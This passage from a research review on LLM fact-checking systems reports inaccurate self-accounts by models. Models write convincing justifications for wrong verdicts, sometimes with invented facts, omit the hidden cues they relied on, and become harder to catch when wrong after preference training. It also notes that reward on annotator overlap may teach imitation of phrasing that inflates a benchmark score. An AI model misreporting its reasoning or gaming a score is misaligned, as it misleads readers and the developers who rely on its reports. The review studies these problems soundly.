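The effect of the rules ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for one judge to a loss of 15 for another. A rule that works well with one model may need changing when a developer switches to another.

This check used an earlier version of the instructions and left out the rule about reporting words. The researchers also did not determine whether the passages were sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been right. None of the ten models is a leading commercial one. The results make it unlikely that these errors are peculiar to one small model, but they don't show how common the errors are in the best models.

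### Larger models, repeated readings and more roles

In the companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues removed searching to see whether extra computation improves the judgement itself. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, they gave every system the same passages, which mixed the reference evidence with passages written for other claims. They compared three ways of using more computation per claim.

The simplest method was to use a larger judge. Another was to ask the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. The most complicated was a "Tribunal" of several model calls with different roles. Two calls propose findings for or against the claim and quote passages to support them. A program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then interprets each quotation without being told which side proposed it or what it is meant to show.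 The program accepts a finding only if the auditor's interpretation matches the proposer's, then works out the verdict from the accepted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The table gives the number of correct verdicts for each label, with an abstention by the Tribunal counted as "not enough evidence".

| Correct label | 9B judge | 27B judge | Vote of five (9B) | Tribunal (9B) |
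|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (105 claims) | 72 | 44 | 74 | 69 |
| Refuted (105) | 74 | 73 | 83 | 61 |
| Not enough evidence (45) | 33 | 38 | 33 | 34 |
| Conflicting evidence (45) | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| All 300 | 186 | 156 | 196 | 164 |

The larger judge did worse because it abstained more often. One claim said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge called the missing names a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the reference label. The 27B judge answered "not enough evidence". The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge arguably followed them better.

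This is weak evidence against larger models in general, because the researchers developed the instructions with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of all the models, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that often helps larger ones. But it does show that a developer can't assume a bigger model from the same family will judge better without testing it.

Voting added ten correct verdicts. Replacing the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one added nine, at a similar cost, but it also overturned seven verdicts that the judge had got right. Both gains are modest, given that reordering the passages alone changed whether the answer was right on 8% of claims.

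The Tribunal's results depended mainly on which model served as auditor, and changing the models that proposed findings made little difference. Using an auditor from another company's model family did not make the errors more independent. The 27B Qwen judge and a Gemma judge of similar size were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Some of the Tribunal's rules also backfired. On the claim about Kenyan tourism, all three judges described in the paper answered "refuted", but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In one version, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule required claims to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this one gave no date.

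### Guidance from professional fact-checkers

Another approach is to give the model guidance based on how professional fact-checkers work. SkillCheck, the system in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, uses the published guidelines of the fact-checking team at Agence France-Presse (AFP), an international news agency. A language model converted the parts about finding and weighing evidence into ten short guides on subjects such as checking quotations, verifying statistics and deciding whether evidence is sufficient. At each step, the agent picks the guides it needs.

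On 491 AVeriTeC claims, the guides improved the accuracy of all four models tested. GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 74.8%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 69.4% to 74.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the highest score, 76.9%, up from 73.9%. A Qwen model gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. On 199 claims checked against the open web, three models gained between 5.6 and 7.0 points.

Giving the agents AFP's original documents helped much less, adding 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The documents mix usable procedures with editorial policy and advice meant for people. Most of the benefit of guidance came from better searching, which fits other evidence that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Guidance during the search alone added 3.0 points for both GPT models, and extending it to the verdict added another 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

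The guides make each claim more expensive to check because the model has to process far more text. They raised GPT-4o's cost per claim from about 1.1 cents to 7.0 cents. But GPT-4o-mini with the guides cost only 0.4 cents per claim and was more accurate than GPT-4o without them.

Two cases show how the guides affect verdicts. The first is a claim that Amy Coney Barrett said at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that having seven children had made her used to stupid questions. Without the guides, the system found that she had held up a blank notepad at the hearing and accepted this as support for the whole story. With them, it checked the quotation separately, found no source for the wording and answered "refuted", the reference label. A confirmation hearing leaves a full public record, so the absence of a memorable remark from that record is good evidence that nobody made it, although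 a missing source is strictly only a lack of evidence.

The other claim was that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. Without guides, the system found estimates of 53–54% and answered "supported", which matched the label. With guides, it looked for official statistics for the exact year, didn't find any and answered "not enough evidence". The strictness that helped the system expose the invented quotation also kept it from accepting a figure that was close enough.

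### When to abstain

A model should abstain when the evidence does not settle the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether models do this by removing the reference evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still gave a firm verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the reference label (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or the model had learned the answer in training.

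Other verdicts had no real basis. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the passages was an answer that identified a prank website called React 365 as the source of an unrelated story. The 9B Tribunal treated this as evidence that the vegan claim came from a prank site and returned "refuted". The check on quotations did not catch the error because the quotation was genuine.

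A system should abstain more readily when wrong verdicts do more harm. With the reference evidence present, the 9B judge gave 153 correct firm verdicts and 50 wrong ones (counting "conflicting evidence" as firm), while the 27B judge gave 118 correct and 28 wrong. The larger judge therefore gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts but also 35 fewer correct ones. If a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the larger judge is better, despite its lower accuracy. Wrong verdicts could easily do that much harm in a system that publishes corrections under strangers' posts, though this threshold would change with the mix of claims.

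Benchmarks give little credit for this kind of caution, and systems have done badly on the two uncertain labels. Even with the reference evidence, the first AVeriTeC system, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues built in 2023, scored 0.74 on refuted claims, 0.59 on "not enough evidence" and 0.15 on "conflicting evidence". These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system overuses a label or misses claims that deserve it. The system chose "conflicting evidence" whenever one passage seemed to support the claim and another to refute it. About 90% of those verdicts were wrong, often because the system mistook background information for a contradiction.

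Newer systems still have this problem. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no entrant in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either uncertain label. SkillCheck with GPT-4o got 74.8% of verdicts right, but its F1 score, averaged equally across the four labels, was only 50.2%.

Competitors also have little reason to get better at predicting these labels, because they are rare. In the 2025 test set that Akhtar and colleagues describe, 4.2% of claims were labeled "not enough evidence" and 1.7% "conflicting evidence", so a system that never used either label could still get 94.1% of the verdicts right.

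## How models write explanations, and how readers judge them in controlled studies

An explanation matches the evidence if everything in it follows from the sources it cites. It is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached the verdict. It is persuasive if readers believe it.

An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model labels the post about Fennbridge's trees "refuted" only because its angry tone resembles that of false posts in the training data. When a user asks why, the model cites the council's register, which lists 5,200 trees planted. This explanation matches the evidence and would persuade most readers, but it is not faithful, because the model did not use the register to reach its verdict. The same model could wrongly reject another angry post and explain that verdict just as fluently.

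### Explanations written after the fact

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested whether a model's justification would support a verdict the model had not reached. LLaDA-8B can fill in the words of an answer in any order, so Devasier inserted a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification around it, using claims and evidence from AVeriTeC. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts.

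One claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, which is true. The evidence mentioned her confirmation but not the date. With the verdict already filled in as "refuted", the model wrote that the date was wrong and that the Senate had confirmed her on 26 September. A reader who did not check could easily believe such a precise correction.

Devasier then reversed the test, giving the model the flawed justifications and asking for the verdict. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it had justifications written by human annotators. The justifications therefore influenced the verdict, even though the model normally reached a verdict before finishing the justification.

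LLaDA-8B is small and, unlike most language models, does not write from left to right, but there is similar evidence for ordinary models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used hidden cues to answer questions and then left the cues out of their explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests that this happens because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it produced the answer. People have a similar problem, according to *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), and can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes experimenters have secretly altered.

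For someone reading a note, an explanation's match with the evidence matters more than its faithfulness, because the reader can open the link and check. Faithfulness matters more to a developer or fact-checker who has to decide when to rely on the system.

### Convincing or easy to check

A useful explanation should also help readers notice when the answer is wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had raters judge whether models' answers were correct, with and without the models' justifications. Three language models did most of the rating, after the researchers compared their ratings with those of 19 students on a sample of maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them.

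More accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for this purpose, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues studied one small model's wrong answers to school maths problems, using only those that raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. With the model's justifications, raters caught 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on examples of preferred responses and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the training made every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Rewording the justifications did not help, but adding information from an outside check did.

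The questions covered maths and general knowledge, so the figures don't apply directly to fact-checks, but they support the concern about tuning note writers for high ratings.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. All ten stressed that readers should be able to repeat a check, including one made by software. They wanted the software to list the sources it searched, the search terms it used and its reasons for choosing the evidence, and to point to the exact passage or video frame behind the verdict.

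Several participants found confidence percentages unhelpful. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted to be told the reason for the doubt, such as that a key report was written by a scientist with a history of retracted papers.

They disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful to the tool's inner workings. Some would accept an unfaithful explanation if it was easy to follow, while another worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Their own articles also simplify the research process, presenting messy work as a series of logical steps.

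Software can meet much of this demand without solving the problem of faithfulness, by automatically logging its searches and the pages it opened. A community note, however, has room for little more than a sentence or two and a link.

### MUSE: writing from a web search

Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*, describe an early system called MUSE. Its main version used GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and works as follows:

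1. GPT-4 writes several search queries from the post, leaving out opinions and emojis.
2. The system runs the queries on Google and discards irrelevant pages.
3. It ranks the remaining pages using published ratings of each publisher's accuracy and political bias.
4. It extracts evidence from the best-rated publishers first, and stops when two pages refute the post or the credible pages run out.
5. GPT-4 writes a response from this evidence, with links.

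If the post includes a picture, other programs first describe it, identify any celebrities and read any text in it.

Ten fact-checking experts scored responses to 232 posts from 2021 to 2023 without knowing who or what had written them. MUSE, restricted to pages published before each post, averaged 8.1 out of 10. Volunteers' notes with high helpfulness scores averaged 6.3, GPT-4 alone averaged 5.9, and volunteers' notes with average helpfulness scores averaged 5.2. The experts found 74% of MUSE's responses completely factual, compared with 59% of the notes with high helpfulness scores.

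The search component also made the links more reliable. Nearly half of the links GPT-4 gave on its own led to missing pages. In a later automated check, 43% of the references from the newer GPT-5.5, also working alone, were unreachable or irrelevant, compared with 2% of those from MUSE.

The scoring may have favoured MUSE, because several criteria rewarded completeness and the volunteers had to keep their notes short. The experts judged 94% of the posts to be at least partly inaccurate or misleading, so the test provides little evidence about how often MUSE would "correct" a true post.

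### Supernotes: merging what volunteers wrote

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) starts with notes that volunteers have already written. Often several notes on a post each contain part of the answer, but none gets enough support to appear. For example, one post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. The Supernote combined two notes, one explaining that he lacked the authority and the other that his administration planned to remove medical debt from credit reports.

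GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts from different selections of the existing notes. A simulated jury then scores them. Each juror represents a real contributor with two numbers, one for how readily that person rates notes helpful and one for their viewpoint. A neural network trained on public Community Notes ratings predicts how each juror would rate each draft, and X's algorithm combines the predictions. The system rejects drafts that are too long, use biased or speculative language, or include links that were not in the original notes. The highest-scoring remaining draft becomes the Supernote.

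De and colleagues checked the jury against real ratings. It picked the best-rated note on a post 70% of the time, but only 49% when the post had more than three notes.

Forty-two paid American participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, then compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a smaller experiment, a different group preferred the jury's choice to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time. Choosing among drafts helps, but merging the notes probably accounts for much of the gain.

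The 75.2% applies only to posts for which the jury had already scored the Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.4, the score at which X counts a note as helpful. De and colleagues also left out posts that already had a note rated helpful. When they ran X's algorithm on the participants' ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, both below the threshold. But each note had only about five ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

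The jury predicts whether people will like a note but does not check whether it is true. If the volunteers' notes share an error, the Supernote will probably repeat it.

Simulated readers can also mislead. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model replaced emotive words in liberal headlines with milder ones. All six models used to simulate conservative readers responded well to the change, but real conservatives showed no effect. The Supernotes jury has a firmer basis because it was trained on real ratings of real notes.

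### GitSearch: looking for what is missing

Supernotes require notes that volunteers have already written. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) presents GitSearch, which can start from the post alone and also uses any existing notes.

A model first lists gaps in the available information and gives each one a severity score and a search query. The gaps fall into six types, including claims without evidence, vague references, missing context and contradictions between notes. A model with web access then searches for the missing information and writes a short article. Finally, a model without web access condenses the article into a note, using only facts and links from the article.

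For example, one post alleged that Democrats had voted for the US government to publish child sexual abuse material, but it did not name the law. Five volunteers' notes disagreed about the post. GitSearch marked the missing name as a gap and identified the law as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

GitSearch produced notes for 99% of 488 political posts, while a simplified version of Supernotes could cover only 54%. Two evaluators with research experience each judged notes on 50 posts. They preferred GitSearch's notes to human notes that X had rated helpful in 69% of comparisons, mainly because GitSearch's gave more context. GitSearch's notes were also longer (about 225 characters against 188), but they kept their advantage after the researchers accounted for length.

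The evaluators also preferred GitSearch to an ordinary web search by the same model in 59% of comparisons. With 100 posts, a split that narrow could be due to chance, although GitSearch also had a higher average rating (3.87 versus 3.44 out of 5).

The volunteers wrote their notes while events were unfolding, whereas GitSearch searched months later, when more evidence was available. GitSearch also performed poorly on posts that depended on the surrounding conversation. In one case it misinterpreted the word "this" and wrote a note about the wrong subject.

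### What fact-checks do to readers' beliefs

Judges may prefer an explanation that does little to correct readers' beliefs. Zhou and colleagues also showed posts and corrections to 988 Americans. After reading MUSE's response, participants' belief that a false post was misleading rose from 4.5 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Volunteers' notes produced no significant change. Readers found MUSE's responses and the volunteers' high-scoring notes about equally trustworthy, although the experts had rated MUSE much higher. None of the corrections significantly changed people's willingness to share the posts, which was already low.

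An earlier experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had less encouraging results. Participants judged 40 political headlines, half of them true, with or without fact-checks by ChatGPT. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Human-written checks, which the team tested later, raised it by 18.1 points.

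The main problem was the quality of the verdicts from ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 and had no search tool. It identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates its accuracy as about 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong. The human checks opened with a clear verdict and described the publisher's reputation. The experiment therefore compared good fact-checks with poor ones, and can't show whether readers respond differently to people and models when both are right.

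ChatGPT's mistakes misled readers. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, though there were only two such headlines.

A more recent study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), tested a much better fact-checker. This was a chatbot with left-leaning and right-leaning versions, both using GPT-5.1 with web search. It gave correct verdicts on 80–91% of headlines, depending on the version and the type of headline. In the study, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines, discussed them with the chatbot and rated them again. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

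| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Participants followed the chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust in the headline about as much as a correct one increased it. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that a chatbot politically distant from the participant was less effective at building trust in true headlines that were also politically distant from them.

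The chatbot's mistakes were not randomly assigned, so the headlines it got wrong may have differed from the others. Even so, both studies suggest that readers rely heavily on the verdict and often miss errors. A more accurate model would therefore help most readers, but its remaining mistakes would still mislead them.

### Why recruited judges may differ from real users

Li and Bakker argue that tests with recruited judges miss much of what happens on a live platform. One difference is how closely people read each note. De and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour and required them to rate every note they were shown. Contributors on X are volunteers who choose what to rate. Ordinary readers may only glance at a note and could easily miss the extra context that made evaluators prefer GitSearch.

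Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and adjust their answers, which is called a demand effect. Li and Bakker cite earlier research on this problem but did not measure it. The risk depends on the study's design. In the Supernotes experiment, participants who guessed its purpose still had no label to show which note to favour. Participants in the study by He and colleagues rated a headline, read a verdict and then rated the headline again, so some may have changed their rating because they thought they were expected to.

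Controlled studies also differ from X in how they present notes to raters. Researchers usually show competing notes together and give them equal prominence. On X, notes appear at different times, earlier ones tend to collect more ratings, and a rater may learn the facts from one note before judging another. In Li and Bakker's live trial, AI notes received more favourable ratings than human notes, but a smaller share of the AI notes reached the public, possibly because most of the human notes had appeared first.

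## What a benchmark score measures

Benchmarks involve no readers, so researchers can repeat them cheaply. AVeriTeC has two main scores, accuracy and the AVeriTeC score, which can rank the same systems differently.

### How AVeriTeC produces a score

Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 articles by fact-checking organisations. They discarded duplicates and pages they could not open, then predictions, opinions and claims that depended on a picture or video. For each remaining claim, annotators turned the journalist's reasoning into questions and answers, about 2.6 questions per claim, and linked the answers to web pages. These question-and-answer pairs are the reference evidence.

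The claims are split by date, in order, into 3,068 for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. Researchers often report results on the development claims because the test claims have no public labels. The development claims date from late August to October 2020, and 61% are labelled "refuted".

A system returns a verdict and up to ten question-and-answer pairs of its own. Scoring software matches each reference pair with at most one of the system's pairs, in whichever arrangement gives the highest total similarity. It then calculates:

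evidence score = total similarity of the matched pairs / number of reference pairs

The original similarity measure was METEOR, which is based on word overlap, and the threshold was 0.25. Suppose a claim has two reference pairs, and the system's best matches for them score 0.40 and 0.16. The evidence score is 0.28, which is above the threshold. If the system had found only the first match, the evidence score would be 0.20, and the claim would count as a failure even with the right verdict. Irrelevant extra pairs do not lower the score.

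The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and an evidence score that reaches the threshold. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 verdicts right and has adequate evidence for 50 of those 70. Its accuracy is 70%, and its AVeriTeC score is 0.50. The score gives no credit for the other 20 correct verdicts, whether they were guesses, came from training data, or were based on good evidence that differed from the annotators'.

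In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write questions, search for answers and give a verdict. One version, built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 70.2% accuracy and a score of 0.480, which counts only correct verdicts that come with matching evidence. In the same tests, HerO with one small Qwen model reached 69.2% accuracy and a score of 0.444, while InFact with another reached 56.9% and 0.453. InFact got far fewer verdicts right than HerO but scored slightly higher because about 80% of its correct verdicts came with matching evidence, compared with 64% for HerO.

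During training, Yang and colleagues rewarded their models for word overlap with the annotators' questions and answers, which is also what the score measures. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the seven-billion-parameter version reached 62.8% accuracy and a score of 0.310. Adding the overlap reward probably improved the searching, since accuracy rose by seven points. But some of the much larger rise in the score may come from the model learning to imitate the annotators' phrasing.

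### The 2025 competition and the results of 2026

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition was a test of efficient systems. Entrants could use only models with publicly available weights, had to search a fixed evidence store, and had one minute per claim on a graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory. The organisers also replaced word overlap with a measure called Ev2R. A language model breaks the reference evidence into separate facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence covers. Yoon and colleagues, who entered HerO 2, give these results:

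| System | AVeriTeC score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.332 | 53.7 |
| HerO 2 | 0.271 | 29.2 |
| yellow_flash | 0.253 | 31.7 |
| Baseline | 0.202 | 33.9 |

The winner therefore gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence on a third of the claims. Its score is not comparable with the other system's score of 0.480, because the two use different measures of evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* applied the older measure to AIC CTU, probably on different claims, and the score was 0.536.

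Many results from 2026 include only accuracy. GPT-5.4's 77.0% with web search and SkillCheck's 76.9% in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* are among the highest. Both are effectively the same as the 76.4% that Putta and colleagues reported in 2025, because half a percentage point on 500 claims is only two or three verdicts.

### The same systems on four datasets

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, from August 2026, compares nine models on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, which systems check against research abstracts. ClimateFEVER pairs claims about the climate with Wikipedia passages. ClimateCheck has informal social media posts about the climate, with 394,269 scientific abstracts to search. The nine models include random guessing, simple classifiers, two Llama models and two entrants from the 2025 competition, AIC CTU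 and Sanctuary. (The paper calls Sanctuary the runner-up, but the results that Yoon and colleagues give put HerO 2 second.)

The table shows accuracy for some of them. The word-based classifier reads only the claim and has no evidence.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 55.2% | 42.7% | 60.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
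| Llama 3.1 70B, with retrieved evidence | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Sanctuary | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| AIC CTU | 60.6% | 56.6% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

Sanctuary is far ahead on SciFact but near the bottom on ClimateCheck. Rankings depend on the metric as much as on the dataset. On AVeriTeC, Sanctuary is ten points more accurate than AIC CTU, but its AVeriTeC score is 0.220, compared with 0.536 for AIC CTU.

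On ClimateCheck, the word-based classifier beat every system that used evidence by at least 20 points. It had trained on other ClimateCheck claims and could learn which words tend to go with which label, which is a weakness of the dataset. But the evidence-based systems also had a separate problem, since Llama 70B lost 19 points when it received retrieved abstracts. A post that begins "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares almost no words with the scientific papers that would support it, so the search returned unrelated ones.

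When the researchers replaced retrieved evidence with reference evidence, the two Llama models gained 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Both Llama models date from 2024, however, and a smaller test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, complicates the conclusion:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
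|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model scored 49 points higher with reference evidence than with retrieved passages, but reference evidence produced only four more correct verdicts than no evidence. On ClimateCheck it produced one more. Poor passages lowered the score far more than good evidence raised it, perhaps because the instructions asked for a verdict based on the evidence, and irrelevant passages then lead to "not enough evidence". The samples are small, but they suggest that a strong recent model can get most AVeriTeC verdicts right without searching. If so, high accuracy would be a poor measure of how well it searches.

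### From a high score to live performance

The argument that a system with a high score will also work on a live platform rests on four premises:

1. The claims in the test resemble the claims on the platform.
2. The evidence available in the test will also be available on the platform.
3. Each claim has a settled label.
4. The score measures what the platform needs.

If any of them is false, the system may still work, but the score is not enough to show it.

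### Claims in the test and on the platform

Journalists chose AVeriTeC's claims, and annotators then rewrote them so that each makes sense on its own. Live posts can be sarcastic, incomplete or mostly pictures, and many are not in English. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) draws newer claims from 104 fact-checking organisations. Only 39% of the claims in the benchmark are in English, and by the end of 2025 more than a quarter of the claims processed for it involved AI-generated images or video.

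SkillCheck with GPT-4o scored 74.8% on AVeriTeC but 60.1% on 199 newer claims that it had to check on the open web. Some of those claims included images, and one of the labels was different, so the drop has several possible causes.

The proportion of true claims also differs, because journalists mostly investigate statements they suspect are false. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. Tests built from such claims show little about how a system treats true posts, so they can make its corrections look more reliable than they would be in practice.

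Suppose a system answers "refuted" for 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In a test with 60 false claims and 40 true ones, it gives 54 correct refutations and four wrong ones, so 93% of its refutations are right. If the same system checks 100 posts of which only ten are false, it gives nine correct refutations and nine wrong ones, so only half are right. On X, users request notes on posts they find suspicious, so the share of false posts is probably higher than 10%. A developer still needs to know the system's error rate on true claims, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy alone.

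### Evidence that appears only after the fact-check

PolitiFact examined the false claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Glockner and colleagues point out that before the fact-check, no source would have stated that vaccine production does *not* kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write it. The fact-checkers instead found that people believed the claim because they falsely assumed the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

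To see how common such cases are, the researchers studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers used evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In 49 cases, they had to know where the claim came from. In 35 of these, they showed that the claimant's source or reasoning did not support the claim, and in the other 14, they showed that the source, such as a satirical article, was not credible. In most of the remaining cases, they found no trustworthy support for the claim.

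One claim was that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from the US aid agency. A system that only compares the claim with published figures could not have reached that verdict.

A fact-checking article supplies evidence that was missing before it was published, so a test that lets systems find the article leaks the answer. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found that every one with real-world false claims either contained such leaks or had evidence that did not justify the labels. They found that models trained on MultiFC, a large dataset, relied on the leaked material.

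AVeriTeC's date limits are a response to this criticism, but some leaks remain. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. Search tools without a date limit are a bigger problem. When Putta and colleagues tested GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search, it scored 74.6% on AVeriTeC but often retrieved the fact-checks used to build the dataset.

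The objection from 2022 concerned systems that search only for text related to a claim's content. It applies less to current agents, which can look for the claim's origin and examine it. But finding the origin is not always enough. In tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge abstained on four claims even though the evidence traced them to satirical or fabricated news sites. Live evidence may also be incomplete or altered, and Shah notes that standard benchmarks, including AVeriTeC, do not test for this.

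### When the answer is in the context

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an existing fact-check helps models rate political claims. The researchers asked 15 models to place more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and weights every label equally.

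Standard models without outside sources scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed to reason step by step scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the two Gemini models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given nine summaries.

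Each summary that DeVerna and colleagues gave the models ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the nine in 98% of cases. A model could therefore succeed by recognising the matching claim and copying the label. This weakens the evidence for their conclusion that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. The web search results have a similar problem, since 44–46% of the answers from the search-enabled GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

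The study makes a good case for giving systems a database of past fact-checks, because false claims often recur. It can't show how those systems would handle a claim that nobody has checked. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not test them on breaking news.

### Claims newer than the models

A model may also have read about a claim during training. AVeriTeC's development claims are from 2020, and many of the events behind them have had years of coverage since. The size of this advantage is unclear. Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.0% of its AVeriTeC sample right without evidence, but Wang and colleagues measured 53.4% for GPT-5.4 without search. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since a model told to abstain when unsure will score lower from memory.

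*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how well testing on claims newer than the model prevents it from relying on memory. The researchers asked six models to write a fact-checking article from memory on each of 901 claims from the last three months of 2025, then compared the facts in it with those in the professional article. If the two sets of facts were similar enough on three different measures, they counted the claim as one the model could potentially check without searching. The share of such claims ranged from 17% for GPT-5.2 to 29% for Qwen3.5-122B.

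Many of these claims were new statements about old facts. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can reject that claim without any news from 2025, because senators must be at least 30 and he was born in 2006.

The researchers then gave each model search tools through DEFAME and compared its results on the two groups of claims. Accuracy was 5 to 11 points higher on the claims that the model might be able to check from memory. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on those claims, and GPT-5.2 had the highest on the rest.

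This comparison does not establish that live performance would be 5 to 11 points below the benchmark score. Old facts are easier to find as well as remember, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. Live posts also include claims about old facts, and a system can legitimately use stored knowledge, such as the minimum age for senators, to check them. The comparison is more useful for a platform that mainly needs help with new events.

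He and colleagues also isolated 154 claims that none of the six models could check from memory by any of the three measures. The best macro-F1 score on these was 55.9%, from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the highest accuracy was 63.6%. Since 105 of the 154 claims were labelled "refuted", a program that always gave that answer would have had an accuracy of 68.2% but a macro-F1 score of only 27%. The models were therefore doing more than guessing the most common label.

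### The best case for benchmarks

Results on VeriTaS are much more favourable. Rothermel and colleagues add 1,000 recent claims to the benchmark every quarter, and systems may not use sources published after a claim appeared. The claims from early 2026 were newer than every model tested. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 90.5% of these claims as "intact" (acceptable as presented), "compromised" (false or misleading) or "uncertain", and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly classified 89.6%. Without search, the two models scored 81.4% and 62.2%.

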